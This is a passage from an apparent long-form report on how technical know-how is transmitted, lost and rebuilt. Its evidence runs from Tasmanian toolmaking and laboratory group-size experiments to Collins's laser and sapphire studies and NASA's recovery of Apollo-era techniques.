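Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmania had so few kinds of tools. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. People on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of nets. Tasmanians had also once made bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onward.

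Henrich starts from an estimated population of 4,000 Tasmanians and estimates that about 800 could have been learning any one craft. By his formula, 800 learners can maintain a skill with an $a/b$ of up to about 7.3, while 4,000 learners could maintain one with an $a/b$ of up to 8.9. Isolation would therefore have slowly degraded the most difficult crafts but not the easy ones. Stone tools improved somewhat over the period.

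Some archaeologists had suggested that Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they didn't need them on a cold coast. Henrich replies by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, which is farther from the equator and has a similar climate. People there made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process using seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

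Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that Tasmanian tools were good enough for the work people did with them. He thinks people abandon skills more often because they change how they get food than because they run short of experts. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, add that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are harder to make, whereas Henrich's model predicts that they would lose the harder skills first.

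Henrich's other main example of a loss is fishing. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but he mentions a rival theory that the older bones came from seals' stomachs, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished much. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model.

Boyd and colleagues describe a clearer case of loss. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the isolated Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their belongings. For about forty years the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered these tools but could not make them, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them around 1862. This is good evidence that ordinary human ingenuity does not quickly replace lost know-how, even when people know what they are trying to make.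 It is weaker evidence about the effect of population size, because the group lost its experts as well as becoming smaller.

Vaesen and colleagues also attack the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In many small societies people learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, larger populations are no more skilful than smaller ones. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that children start with their parents but later learn from anyone who is clearly better. If people copy the best person only a fraction $p$ of the time, Henrich's formula becomes

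$$\Delta\bar z = p\,[-a + b(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

Change is then slower, but the threshold stays the same unless $p$ is zero. This is a good answer to the objection about parents. It doesn't answer another objection from Vaesen and colleagues, that a group with fewer masters can compensate by practising more.

If the model is right, larger societies should generally have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported it. The results seem to depend on how people live. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that population size predicted the number and complexity of tools in 40 farming and herding societies. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that the risk of running out of food tends to be a better predictor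 among hunter-gatherers.

Henrich and colleagues object that a census is the wrong measure, because the model depends on how many people share information, which may be far more than live in one group. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until researchers measure the sharing. The positive results are also ambiguous, because larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can spend their lives on one craft. Specialisation could produce better tools even though it leaves fewer people learning each craft.

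Henrich treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, while the economist Herbert Simon defined complexity by how much a thing's parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less in models that use Simon's definition. This definition suits machines rather well, since an engineer who changes one part often has to change others to fit.

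### Group size in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide who learns from whom. Maxime Derex of the University of Montpellier and his colleagues published the best-known test of group size in *Nature* in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they recruited 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The students were first shown how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. In each round, they chose one to build and could learn from what others in their group had built. Larger groups more often retained both techniques and improved them.

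Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Such comparisons are difficult partly because sixteen people are more likely than two to include one very good player, even if nobody copies anybody. Researchers therefore have to decide how well a large group should do by luck alone before they can say that copying helped. In *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, Read and Andersson similarly object that Henrich's model reduces the growth of complex artefacts to the statistical fact that larger populations contain more highly skilled people.

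*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022) describes experiments in which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) gave each learner either one or five predecessors to learn from. In one experiment, participants used image-editing software to reproduce a picture. Over ten "generations" of participants, performance improved with five predecessors but not with one. In another, the first generation was trained to tie difficult knots. Later generations lost the skill in both conditions, but faster when they had only one person to learn from.

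Kempe and Mesoudi got a similar result with 80 participants and jigsaw puzzles in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*. Later generations placed more pieces than earlier ones when each person saw three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not when each person saw only one.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports the opposite result for paper planes. Participants saw planes made by one, two or four predecessors and then tried to make planes that flew farther. Among these groups, the planes improved over the generations only when participants had a single predecessor, and they improved about as much as when people worked alone and learned from their own attempts. Participants with more predecessors saw better planes, on average, but did not benefit from them, possibly because they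 could not keep so many designs in mind.

The difference between jigsaws and planes makes some sense, because anyone can see which pieces of a half-finished jigsaw fit together and add them to the pieces from another. It is much harder to look at four paper planes and tell which fold makes one fly well. Extra examples probably help most when learners can tell which parts are worth copying, and that takes some understanding.

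Learners may also need to see how something is made. Wasielewski had groups build weight-bearing devices from reed and clay. Groups that could watch others building made better devices over time, but groups that saw only the finished devices did not. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* describes a study in which participants learned to tie knots from finished examples, pictures of the steps, or a partner who could teach them. A finished example was enough for simple knots, but teaching made a difference for the hardest ones.

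### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Derex and his colleagues tested the role of understanding more directly in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). They gave participants a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each participant had five tries, then passed on their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

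Two things affect the wheel's speed. One is how far the weights are from the hub. If the wheel is balanced, has mass $m$, radius $r$ and moment of inertia $I$ (its resistance to being spun), and drops a height $h$ without slipping, its final speed is

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2gh}{1 + I/(mr^2)}}$$

Moving the weights inwards reduces the wheel's moment of inertia, $I$, and makes the wheel faster. The wheel's balance also affects its speed, because a heavier side in the right starting position gives it a quicker start.

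The wheels got faster along the chains, but people late in a chain were no better than people at the start at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In a second version of the experiment, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this didn't speed up progress. Most theories concerned only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore that effect and neglect the other.

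The psychologist François Osiurak disagrees with this account. He and Emanuelle Reynaud argued in *The Elephant in the Room* (2020) that technical reasoning is what lets people learn techniques from others and improve them. On their view, watching someone gives the learner ideas, but the learner still has to work out what that person's actions do. Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), and their participants' understanding did increase along the chains as the wheels improved.

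In another experiment, published in 2022, they gave participants only partial or degraded information about what earlier participants had done. Performance and understanding still improved over the generations, and the solutions became more alike. Blind copying would likely have spread the flaws in that information, so the participants seem to have filled the gaps by working out for themselves what a good solution should look like.

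These results leave open how much understanding technology needs, and part of the disagreement is about how to measure understanding. Someone may have a useful hunch about where to move a weight and still do badly when tested on other wheels. Derex and colleagues showed that people can improve a device without being able to explain or predict its behaviour. But their wheel had only four moving parts, and participants learned its speed within seconds. Somebody who knew the equation could have moved the weights towards the hub on the first try.

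Feedback in most engineering is slower and more expensive than in these experiments. A badly designed bracket may hold for three years and then crack from fatigue, so nobody can improve it in five quick tries. The students also had no instruments, handbooks or drawings, and little time to practise. Engineers use all of these to copy more accurately and to find out why something failed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that copying without much understanding *can* improve a technique, and that having more people to learn from sometimes helps, but they are poor evidence of how much either contributed to the development of pumps and bridges.

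### Stone tools that people can reinvent

Archaeologists can trace knapping, the making of sharp tools by striking flakes off a stone, back more than three million years. *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* (2025) notes that becoming proficient takes years of training. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people in chains of learners picked up simple knapping better when they were taught, especially through speech, than when they had to work backwards from finished tools.

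William Snyder, Jonathan Reeves and Claudio Tennie argued in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) that experiments in which every participant gets help cannot show that early humans must have had teachers. To show that help is necessary, researchers have to test people who get none.

In one experiment, 28 volunteers received suitable raw materials and a puzzle that required a cutting tool, but no one showed them how to make one. Questionnaires afterwards indicated that 25 of them had not known the early knapping techniques, yet they worked the techniques out and made and used sharp flakes. The volunteers had grown up in a culture with knives and had probably cut themselves on broken glass, so they knew they needed a sharp edge. Still, the experiment is one of the few direct tests of whether people need to learn a particular technique from others, and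 it suggests that they don't for the simplest stone tools.

Early humans made large two-sided tools called handaxes for more than a million years, until between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, and changed them very little. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) argues that this is hard to explain if toolmakers learned entirely by copying, because techniques changed much faster afterwards. It suggests that genes may have partly controlled how people made handaxes, somewhat as they do birdsong. If so, a technology that looks traditional can last for a very long time without being wholly cultural.

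In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024), Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps in ancient methods of making stone tools to find out when toolmaking became too complicated for people to reinvent. They estimated that the limit without cumulative culture was about six steps, based on the tools of other primates and experiments with untrained people. Ancient methods clearly exceeded that limit only after about 600,000 years ago, when some took as many as 18 steps.

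This is better evidence for accumulated know-how than the Tasmanian case, since it covers the whole record and compares it with an explicit standard. But a count of steps is a poor measure of how hard each step is to discover. The ceiling is also based on apes, monkeys and human beginners, who mostly had little time or reason to go further. Nobody has measured how much higher it would be for a person with years to experiment, let alone for a different kind of mind.

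## Field studies of engineers at work

The people in these experiments had no clients, suppliers or budgets. Researchers have also interviewed, surveyed and shadowed working engineers to find out how they depend on one another. Their findings strongly support the coordination claim, that engineers work largely by getting other people to do things. It is less clear that a machine would have to work the same way, because some of the talk is needed only when many people share a job.

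### How much of the day goes on other people

Trevelyan and Tilli (2008), in *Longitudinal Study of Australian Engineering Graduates*, recruited 192 people who had just finished engineering degrees at the University of Western Australia. In the second survey, which 160 of them answered, those in work estimated how many hours a week they spent on each of 18 activities. Averaged over the branches of engineering and a small pilot group, their time divided up like this:

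| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Talking face to face or by phone, including meetings and training | 32% |
| E-mail, text messages, reading and writing documents | 28% |
| Searching for information, calculating, designing, coding, debugging | 26% |
| Testing, surveying, maintenance and other work with equipment | 14% |

The first two rows add up to the paper's main result, that the engineers spent about 60% of their time dealing with other people. Trevelyan and Tilli describe nearly two thirds of that time as direct contact, but in their table it is a little over half. Design, drawing and coding together took 6.5% of the engineers' time.

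These figures are rough. The graduates came from one university and ticked ranges such as "5 to 15 hours", and their estimates added up to 55 hours a week when they were working about 49. The categories are a bigger problem for this report's question. Writing a specification counts as dealing with people, while looking up another engineer's test results counts as dealing with data.

Other researchers relied less on estimates. Carol Tenopir and her colleagues spent whole days watching 103 engineers in six American and Indian firms, and found that the engineers spent about a quarter of the day finding or using information. In *Languages for Communication and Cooperation in Collaborative Design*, a study of an aerospace company in 1992, engineers recorded their activities for a week and also estimated a typical week. Gathering information took 13.9% of the recorded week and 12.4% of the estimated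 one, so their estimates for that activity were about right. Neither study measured quite the same thing as Trevelyan and Tilli, so neither confirms the 60%.

Trevelyan's group also interviewed 70 engineers of varying experience. Coordinating and working with others came up more than any other aspect of the job, in 27% of the passages the researchers classified, yet none of the engineers mentioned coordination as such. In their stories, they were always chasing, checking and persuading people, but they apparently didn't think of this as part of engineering.

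### What the talk is for

Part of engineers' work is settling what the customer wants. *AI and its Limitations in 2026* (Trevelyan, 2026), an essay mainly about the limits of language models, gives the example of a reliability engineer who is thinking of buying some software. He asks the seller whether it can produce the reports his management requires. The seller, who has checked every report, says that of course it can. The engineer thinks the software as offered will produce the reports, but the seller means that somebody could configure it to do so at extra cost. Both men know their jobs, and neither has said anything false. Unless one of them asks a further question, they won't discover the misunderstanding until the bill arrives.

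Engineers also talk to get work done by people they have no authority over. A drawing of a bridge seldom shows the temporary supports, jigs and lifting gear that the builders will need. According to Trevelyan and Tilli, everyone assumes that the engineer will know what the site needs and when, or whom to ask if not. They found that standards of workmanship, such as how straight a beam has to be, were often unwritten too. All the engineers interviewed said that a novice took between two and five years to become competent, though they had different ideas of competence.

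Trevelyan writes that finished products seldom match their designs, because parts arrive slightly different from what was expected and workers adjust things on the spot to avoid delay. Many of these changes leave little or no record, so an engineer who has to modify the product five years later may do better to ask the fitter than to study the drawing.

In *Designing Engineers*, Louis Bucciarelli, an engineer at MIT, studies how designers reach agreement. He follows three projects: an X-ray inspection system for airports, a machine for printing photographs, and a solar power system for houses. He consulted on one and helped design the other two. He argues that each specialist works in an "object world", with its own concepts, instruments and ideas of what matters. To an electrical engineer, for example, a solar panel is a source of current, while to a structural engineer it is a large flat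 object that the wind could lift off the roof. A bigger panel produces more current but is harder to hold down, and neither engineer has a formula for how much of one to give up for the other. They have to negotiate, and Bucciarelli concludes that design largely consists of such negotiation.

He also thinks that nobody can reconstruct the process afterwards, and writes in a passage quoted in Surfing Complexity's *You have to go there* (2021) that it is "not recoverable from the artifact", or from the documents. If he is right, even the participants should give conflicting accounts, since they had different interests and responsibilities. This is a good reason for researchers to sit in on meetings. But three projects, described by a man who was working on them, cannot show how much of the negotiation was unavoidable. And somebody who wants to use a solar panel, or make another, may not need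 to know how the participants negotiated its size.

### Stories about photocopiers

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, studied the technicians who repaired the company's copiers. He first took the three-week course on the 1075, a copier Xerox introduced in 1982, so that he could follow their conversations. Brand retells Orr's findings at length in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. The technicians usually worked alone, but they ate together whenever they could, telling each other "war stories" about baffling faults.

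One such story concerned the dicorotrons, four parts that control the electric fields used in copying. In older machines, a short circuit in a dicorotron could burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced a board that survived the short, but the short now crashed the machine and produced the error code E053. The manual's entry for E053 listed various components to replace, with no reference to dicorotrons. Occasionally a second code, F066, also appeared, and its entry did lead to the dicorotrons. The storyteller and a colleague had spent four hours on the fault before they ran the machine long enough to see both codes. Anyone who had heard the story could check the dicorotrons straight away.

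Technicians also got information from customers, and taught them to describe noises and paper jams in the right terms. Around half of the problems came from misuse, such as loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way. One technician started by looking in the wastepaper bin, and he could tell from the bad copies there that the fault was different from the one the customer had reported.

Orr and his colleagues examined the repair manuals in a project for the US Army. *Semantics of Procedures* (Moran, Russell and colleagues, 1988) found that the procedures were decision trees that assumed a single fault and gave no reasons for their steps. Experienced technicians skipped to the list of possible faults at the end, or ignored the procedures and worked from the circuit diagrams. Much of the designers' reasoning never reached the manuals, partly because of company policy. According to Brand,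 Xerox had moved to step-by-step instructions in the 1970s because it hoped to employ less skilled people. The technicians depended on stories partly because their employer had left the explanations out of the manuals.

Xerox later showed that many of the stories could be written down. Its researchers had first built an expert system to diagnose faults. As Whalen and Bobrow (2011) explain in *Communal knowledge sharing*, technicians had little use for help with known problems and wanted help with problems that no standard solution fixed. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and checked themselves. Each tip described a problem, its cause and a solution. After two months of a trial in France, parts costs and repair times were each about 10% lower for the 40 technicians who used Eureka than for 40 similar technicians who did not.

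That is a useful result, and it counts against the idea that such know-how can pass only from person to person. But the tips were written by experts for readers who already knew copiers, and somebody still had to meet each fault first. The dicorotron story is informative here as well. Two technicians found the answer without having heard it from anyone, and what the story gave their colleagues was four hours saved. (Both men had plenty of training and experience to draw on, of course.)

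### The theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a programmer's main product is an understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text is secondary. He calls this understanding a "theory", a term he borrows from Ryle. He thought the text alone was not enough to hand a program over, even though it describes the program completely, which ought to make software easier to pass on than any other kind of engineering. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to change it when the world changes.

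Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the annotated program, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Several times group B proposed additions that would have worked but ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested neat solutions using features that the documents already described at length. Other programmers later took over without group A's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but many patches had made it ineffective.

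He concludes that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it continues to run, and that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He argues that a programmer has to notice similarities between a new demand and what the program already does, and that nobody can reduce these similarities to rules. But a machine might learn to recognise them from examples, as with faces. The compiler story also comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it concerns how well group B's changes fitted the design. Group B's own proposals might have produced a working but ugly compiler.

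Naur's practical advice supports the case for a lone machine more than his theory seems to. He recommends that a new team usually discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, which he thinks is likely to produce a better program at no greater cost. If he is right, continuing a program gracefully requires the old team's theory, but other people can build a theory of their own.

### When the last expert leaves

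Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and change, offer a partial test. A project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of developers whose loss would put it in serious trouble. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) estimated this number for 1,932 popular projects by finding the developers who mainly wrote at least half the files. For 57% of the projects, the estimate was one developer.

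In 315 projects, all the core developers had stopped contributing for at least a year. New core developers took over 128 of them, or 41%. In about 50 of those, all the new core developers were newcomers who had made no recorded change until after the old team left. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Naur, although some newcomers may have had help. Of 29 new maintainers who said what had helped them, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members. When asked about obstacles, new maintainers most often mentioned lack of time, followed by trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code. Three mentioned lack of experience. However, Avelino and colleagues could survey only people who had succeeded, and they did not examine whether the newcomers' changes fitted the original design.

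Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many small ones. Almost 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, compared with 16% in the earlier study, and 27% of those projects attracted a new one. The gap between 90% and 16% is so large that the two studies probably measured different things. Many small projects may stop because the author has lost interest and nobody else needs the program, so the fact that nobody revived a project is weak evidence that nobody *could* understand it.

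Companies have stronger reasons to keep their software going, and losing people does seem to do some harm there. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) cites research suggesting that departures may increase defects in commercial software and that projects with high turnover are less successful.

### Talk that a single builder could skip

Suppose one large system designed a whole product, remembered every decision and worked fast enough to need no colleagues. It would avoid a good deal of conversation. A team of $n$ people contains

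$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so five designers have 10 possible pairings to keep informed and twenty have 190. Teams avoid most of these conversations by dividing the product into parts and agreeing on the interfaces, for example where the bolt holes go. The single system would still have to make the holes line up, and to decide how much wind load to accept for a larger solar panel. But it would not have to persuade a structural engineer. Nor would it need war stories, if the same system had repaired all the copiers.

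How much it saved would depend on its memory. If it forgot why it had chosen a structure, it would be in group B's position when it came back to its own program. It could leave itself notes, but they would have to include the reasons, which Xerox's manuals did not.

Other talk is a way of finding out about the physical world. The copier customer describes a noise because the technician wasn't there to hear it. The fitter has to recall which bracket he moved because nobody corrected the drawing. A builder without such informants would need the same facts, but it could get them by putting a microphone in the copier or measuring the bracket. Asking sometimes takes much less effort, but looking is sometimes more reliable, as it was with the wastepaper bin.

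The surveys do not show how the 60% divides between these purposes, because they recorded how engineers communicated but not why. In a single site meeting, engineers may settle a clash between two designers, learn that the ground is wet, and find out that the client wants a wider door.

The wider door is the hardest requirement to discover without other people. A machine could not find it by measuring the site, and if it watched people use the old door or showed them a model of the new one, it would still be learning from them. Any builder working for someone else has this problem, no matter how much it can remember.

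## Techniques that were copied, lost or rebuilt alone

A client may not know how wide a door he wants until somebody builds one, but an engineer who copies a working machine knows what the copy should do and can tell when it does it. Copying is therefore a fairly clean test of whether know-how can be passed on in writing. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed one attempt to copy a machine as it happened.

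### Seven laboratories and one laser

In the late 1960s, physicists were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. The laser needs an electric discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into a narrow arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", avoided this by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. Each pulse ended before an arc could form, and the short distance across the tube kept the voltage manageable.

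Origin first ran such a laser in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and announced it in 1970 as the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work at much above half atmospheric pressure. The project was small by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

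In the summer of 1971 Collins set out to find everyone in Britain who was building one. At each laboratory he asked who else was doing it. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through applications for research grants, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four, and the citation search one, all of which he already knew about. He found seven in all, two run by the government and five in universities. He interviewed people at each of them, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

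Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was a considerable literature by then. Every laboratory that succeeded after Origin had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

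Even a visit was often not enough, because the hosts did not know which details mattered. A scientist at Origin noticed that another laboratory's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Inductance is a circuit's opposition to changes in current, and this laser needs the current to change extremely fast. If a capacitor $C$ discharges through an inductance $L$, the current peaks after a time

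$$t = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{LC}$$

With plausible values of 20 nanofarads and 0.2 microhenries, the time is about 100 nanoseconds. An extra 30 centimetres of wire adds roughly 0.3 microhenries and raises it to nearly 160 nanoseconds. This is presumably why one lead had to be short in the version of the story Collins likes to tell.

In one laser design, the electrodes had a special curved profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another had shaped its own roughly, with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins estimates that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

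The problem was that the people who passed on the equations had made the job sound harder than it was, not that the equations lacked some unwritten subtlety. A builder who ignored the equations and tried a bent piece of metal would also have found out that the job was easier than it sounded.

### What the laser study leaves open

Scientists left some details out of their articles on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that people publish enough to prove they have done something, but never enough for others to do it too. University laboratories were afraid that bigger ones would take their ideas. They let visitors in and answered their questions, but volunteered nothing else. One scientist said he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Only one British laboratory, a government one that Collins calls "Grimbledon", helped more or less everybody, apparently because it was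 too far ahead to feel threatened. Collins later classed deliberately withheld details as relational knowledge.

The inventors also didn't understand their own device. One of them had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Another respondent said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five. Visiting such a laboratory helps because a visitor can copy details whose importance nobody has noticed, but visits become less necessary as people find out how the device works.

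Collins himself grants that somebody could reinvent the laser without reading anything about it. According to one of his footnotes, Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version, although the simpler one seems not to have occurred to them. And Origin had nobody to visit. Its scientists built the first TEA laser by trial and error, after other people had assured them, in writing and in person, that the principle could not work. (They were trained physicists in a well-equipped laboratory, so this is hardly a case of starting from nothing.)

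The finding about written sources is also weakened because anybody in Britain who got stuck could ring Grimbledon, so few people had much reason to persevere with the articles alone. Shortly before Collins published, a far more detailed article appeared, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers, and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory decided to build from it, and began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. Collins had to publish before the outcome was known. He also says that he chose a field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was new and experimental. I would not conclude much from seven laboratories in any case. They show only that the articles of the early 1970s were inadequate, which leaves open whether a better article would be enough.

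### Measuring how long a crystal rings

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a technique that took far longer to travel. Physicists planning detectors for gravitational waves needed mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, since this keeps down the noise in the detector. They measure this property by the quality factor, $Q$. If a crystal vibrates at frequency $f$ and takes a time $\tau$ to fall to about 37% of its starting amplitude, then

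$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the highest value would imply a decay time $\tau$ of 53 minutes. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

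The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and watches the vibration die away. The trouble is that the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air all drain energy too, and the losses add up:

$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{suspension}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{air}}}$$

Suppose the suspension alone would limit the reading to 50 million. A crystal with a true $Q$ of 400 million would then read about 44 million, even in a perfect vacuum. A clumsy experimenter therefore gets a low value, and a high one is hard to get by accident, which was a sound reason to take the Russians seriously.

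Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian whom Collins calls "Checkhov" then spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high $Q$ on either visit, but the Glasgow physicists were convinced because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked and how reliably Checkhov could predict what would make a reading better or worse. He left them a piece of sapphire. They tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks but measured no $Q$ above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a $Q$ of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

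Their confidence mattered because it kept them going. If $p$ is the initial probability that a result is genuine, and each attempt to repeat a genuine result has a chance $s$ of succeeding, then after $n$ failures the probability should be

$$\frac{p(1-s)^n}{p(1-s)^n + 1 - p}$$

If a technique works but each attempt has only a one-in-fifty chance of success, a long run of failures is weak evidence for a group that was already confident in it. After 100 failures, a group that began with a 50% belief that the technique works should be down to about 12% and considering other projects, while a group that began at 95% should still be at about 72%. Someone with no outside information has to decide for himself whether to try again, and may well give up on a technique that works.

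### The grease

In Collins's account, Checkhov greased the thread either with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and he used the two methods interchangeably. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) correctly describes the second method but leaves out the lard. It reports that Western researchers struggled for years with various lubricants until they realised that one of the Russians was using grease from his skin. The Russians' book, published in English in 1985, mentions pork fat. Skin grease also worked only for some people, and the Glasgow notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

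The Glasgow group changed a good deal besides the grease, so it is impossible to say how much the grease contributed by itself. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. He used fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire. He halved the two and a half hours they had spent pumping out the air before each run, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for trials. Above all, he would go on making tiny adjustments for days when they would have accepted the same reading after a morning.

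Collins sorts the knowledge that passes between laboratories into five kinds. The most contentious kind covers abilities like speaking one's native language, which some people think can only be explained as social accomplishments. He sees no sign that this kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the language of physics. The knowledge that did pass was either easier to show than to describe, like the right amount of lard, or something nobody had thought worth mentioning. The Russians had found much of it by trial and error, and another patient experimenter could do the same.

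In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an apparently independent replication using tungsten wire, and an American group measured high values in glass by a different method. Collins also suggests a partial remedy, which is for experimenters to publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. A reader who knew that the first success had taken 165 runs would not give up after 20.

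### Engines and heat shields

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that even nuclear weapons designers could lose their skills if they stopped practising them. The usual civilian example is the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, whose blueprints NASA is said to have lost.

The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* says it is partly true that the Saturn V's records were lost. The surviving records have large gaps, but there was never a complete set. Contractors kept much of the documentation, had no obligation to preserve it afterwards, and scrapped the special tools. The rocket's F-1 engines were better documented. Their maker, Rocketdyne, compiled twenty volumes on how to produce them and recorded interviews in which its workers described difficult parts and the tricks they had learned. In 1992 the company estimated that it could restart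 production for $315 million, less than a fifth of the engine's inflation-adjusted development cost of $1.77 billion. It could still call on 324 people with F-1 experience, 76 of them retired.

NASA never ordered the engines, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right. But some engineers born after the engine last flew got part of one working. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes how they pulled out the old drawings, took apart two gas generators, which drive the engine's fuel pump, and scanned the pieces. They printed some new parts in metal and fired a generator on a test stand in January 2013.

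They were not trying to make an exact replacement, and a company studying a modern version didn't want to make one either. The original engines were largely hand-welded. Day reports in *A mighty thunderous silence* that the new design cut one major section from 5,600 parts to 40. Some of the welders' know-how would have been lost, but nobody would have needed it. NASA later dropped the studies.

The heat shield of the Apollo capsule is a better example of a lost technique. NASA wanted to use the same material, called Avcoat, for its new Orion capsule, but much of the documentation was gone. NASA's *Orion Heat Shield Manufacturing Prototype* describes a full-size practice shield that engineers made in 2008 and 2009, and notes that rediscovering the process was not easy. The shield that flew in December 2014 survived re-entry. It had 320,000 small cells filled with Avcoat and took eight months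 to make (Sheridan 2014, *Orion launch is trial by fire for Apollo-era heat shield*). People recovered the technique, but they knew it was possible, knew what the material was, and had a modern aerospace industry to help them.

Losing practice can be expensive even when an industry keeps going. Britain left a long gap between designing its Vanguard submarines and starting on the Astute class, and RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2011 that the country's skills in designing and building submarines had atrophied in the meantime. The Astute submarines were still built, but the loss of skills made the programme slower and more expensive. The Ministry of Defence added to the delays and costs by giving industry responsibilities it was not ready for and expecting too much of new design software.

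### Copying everything

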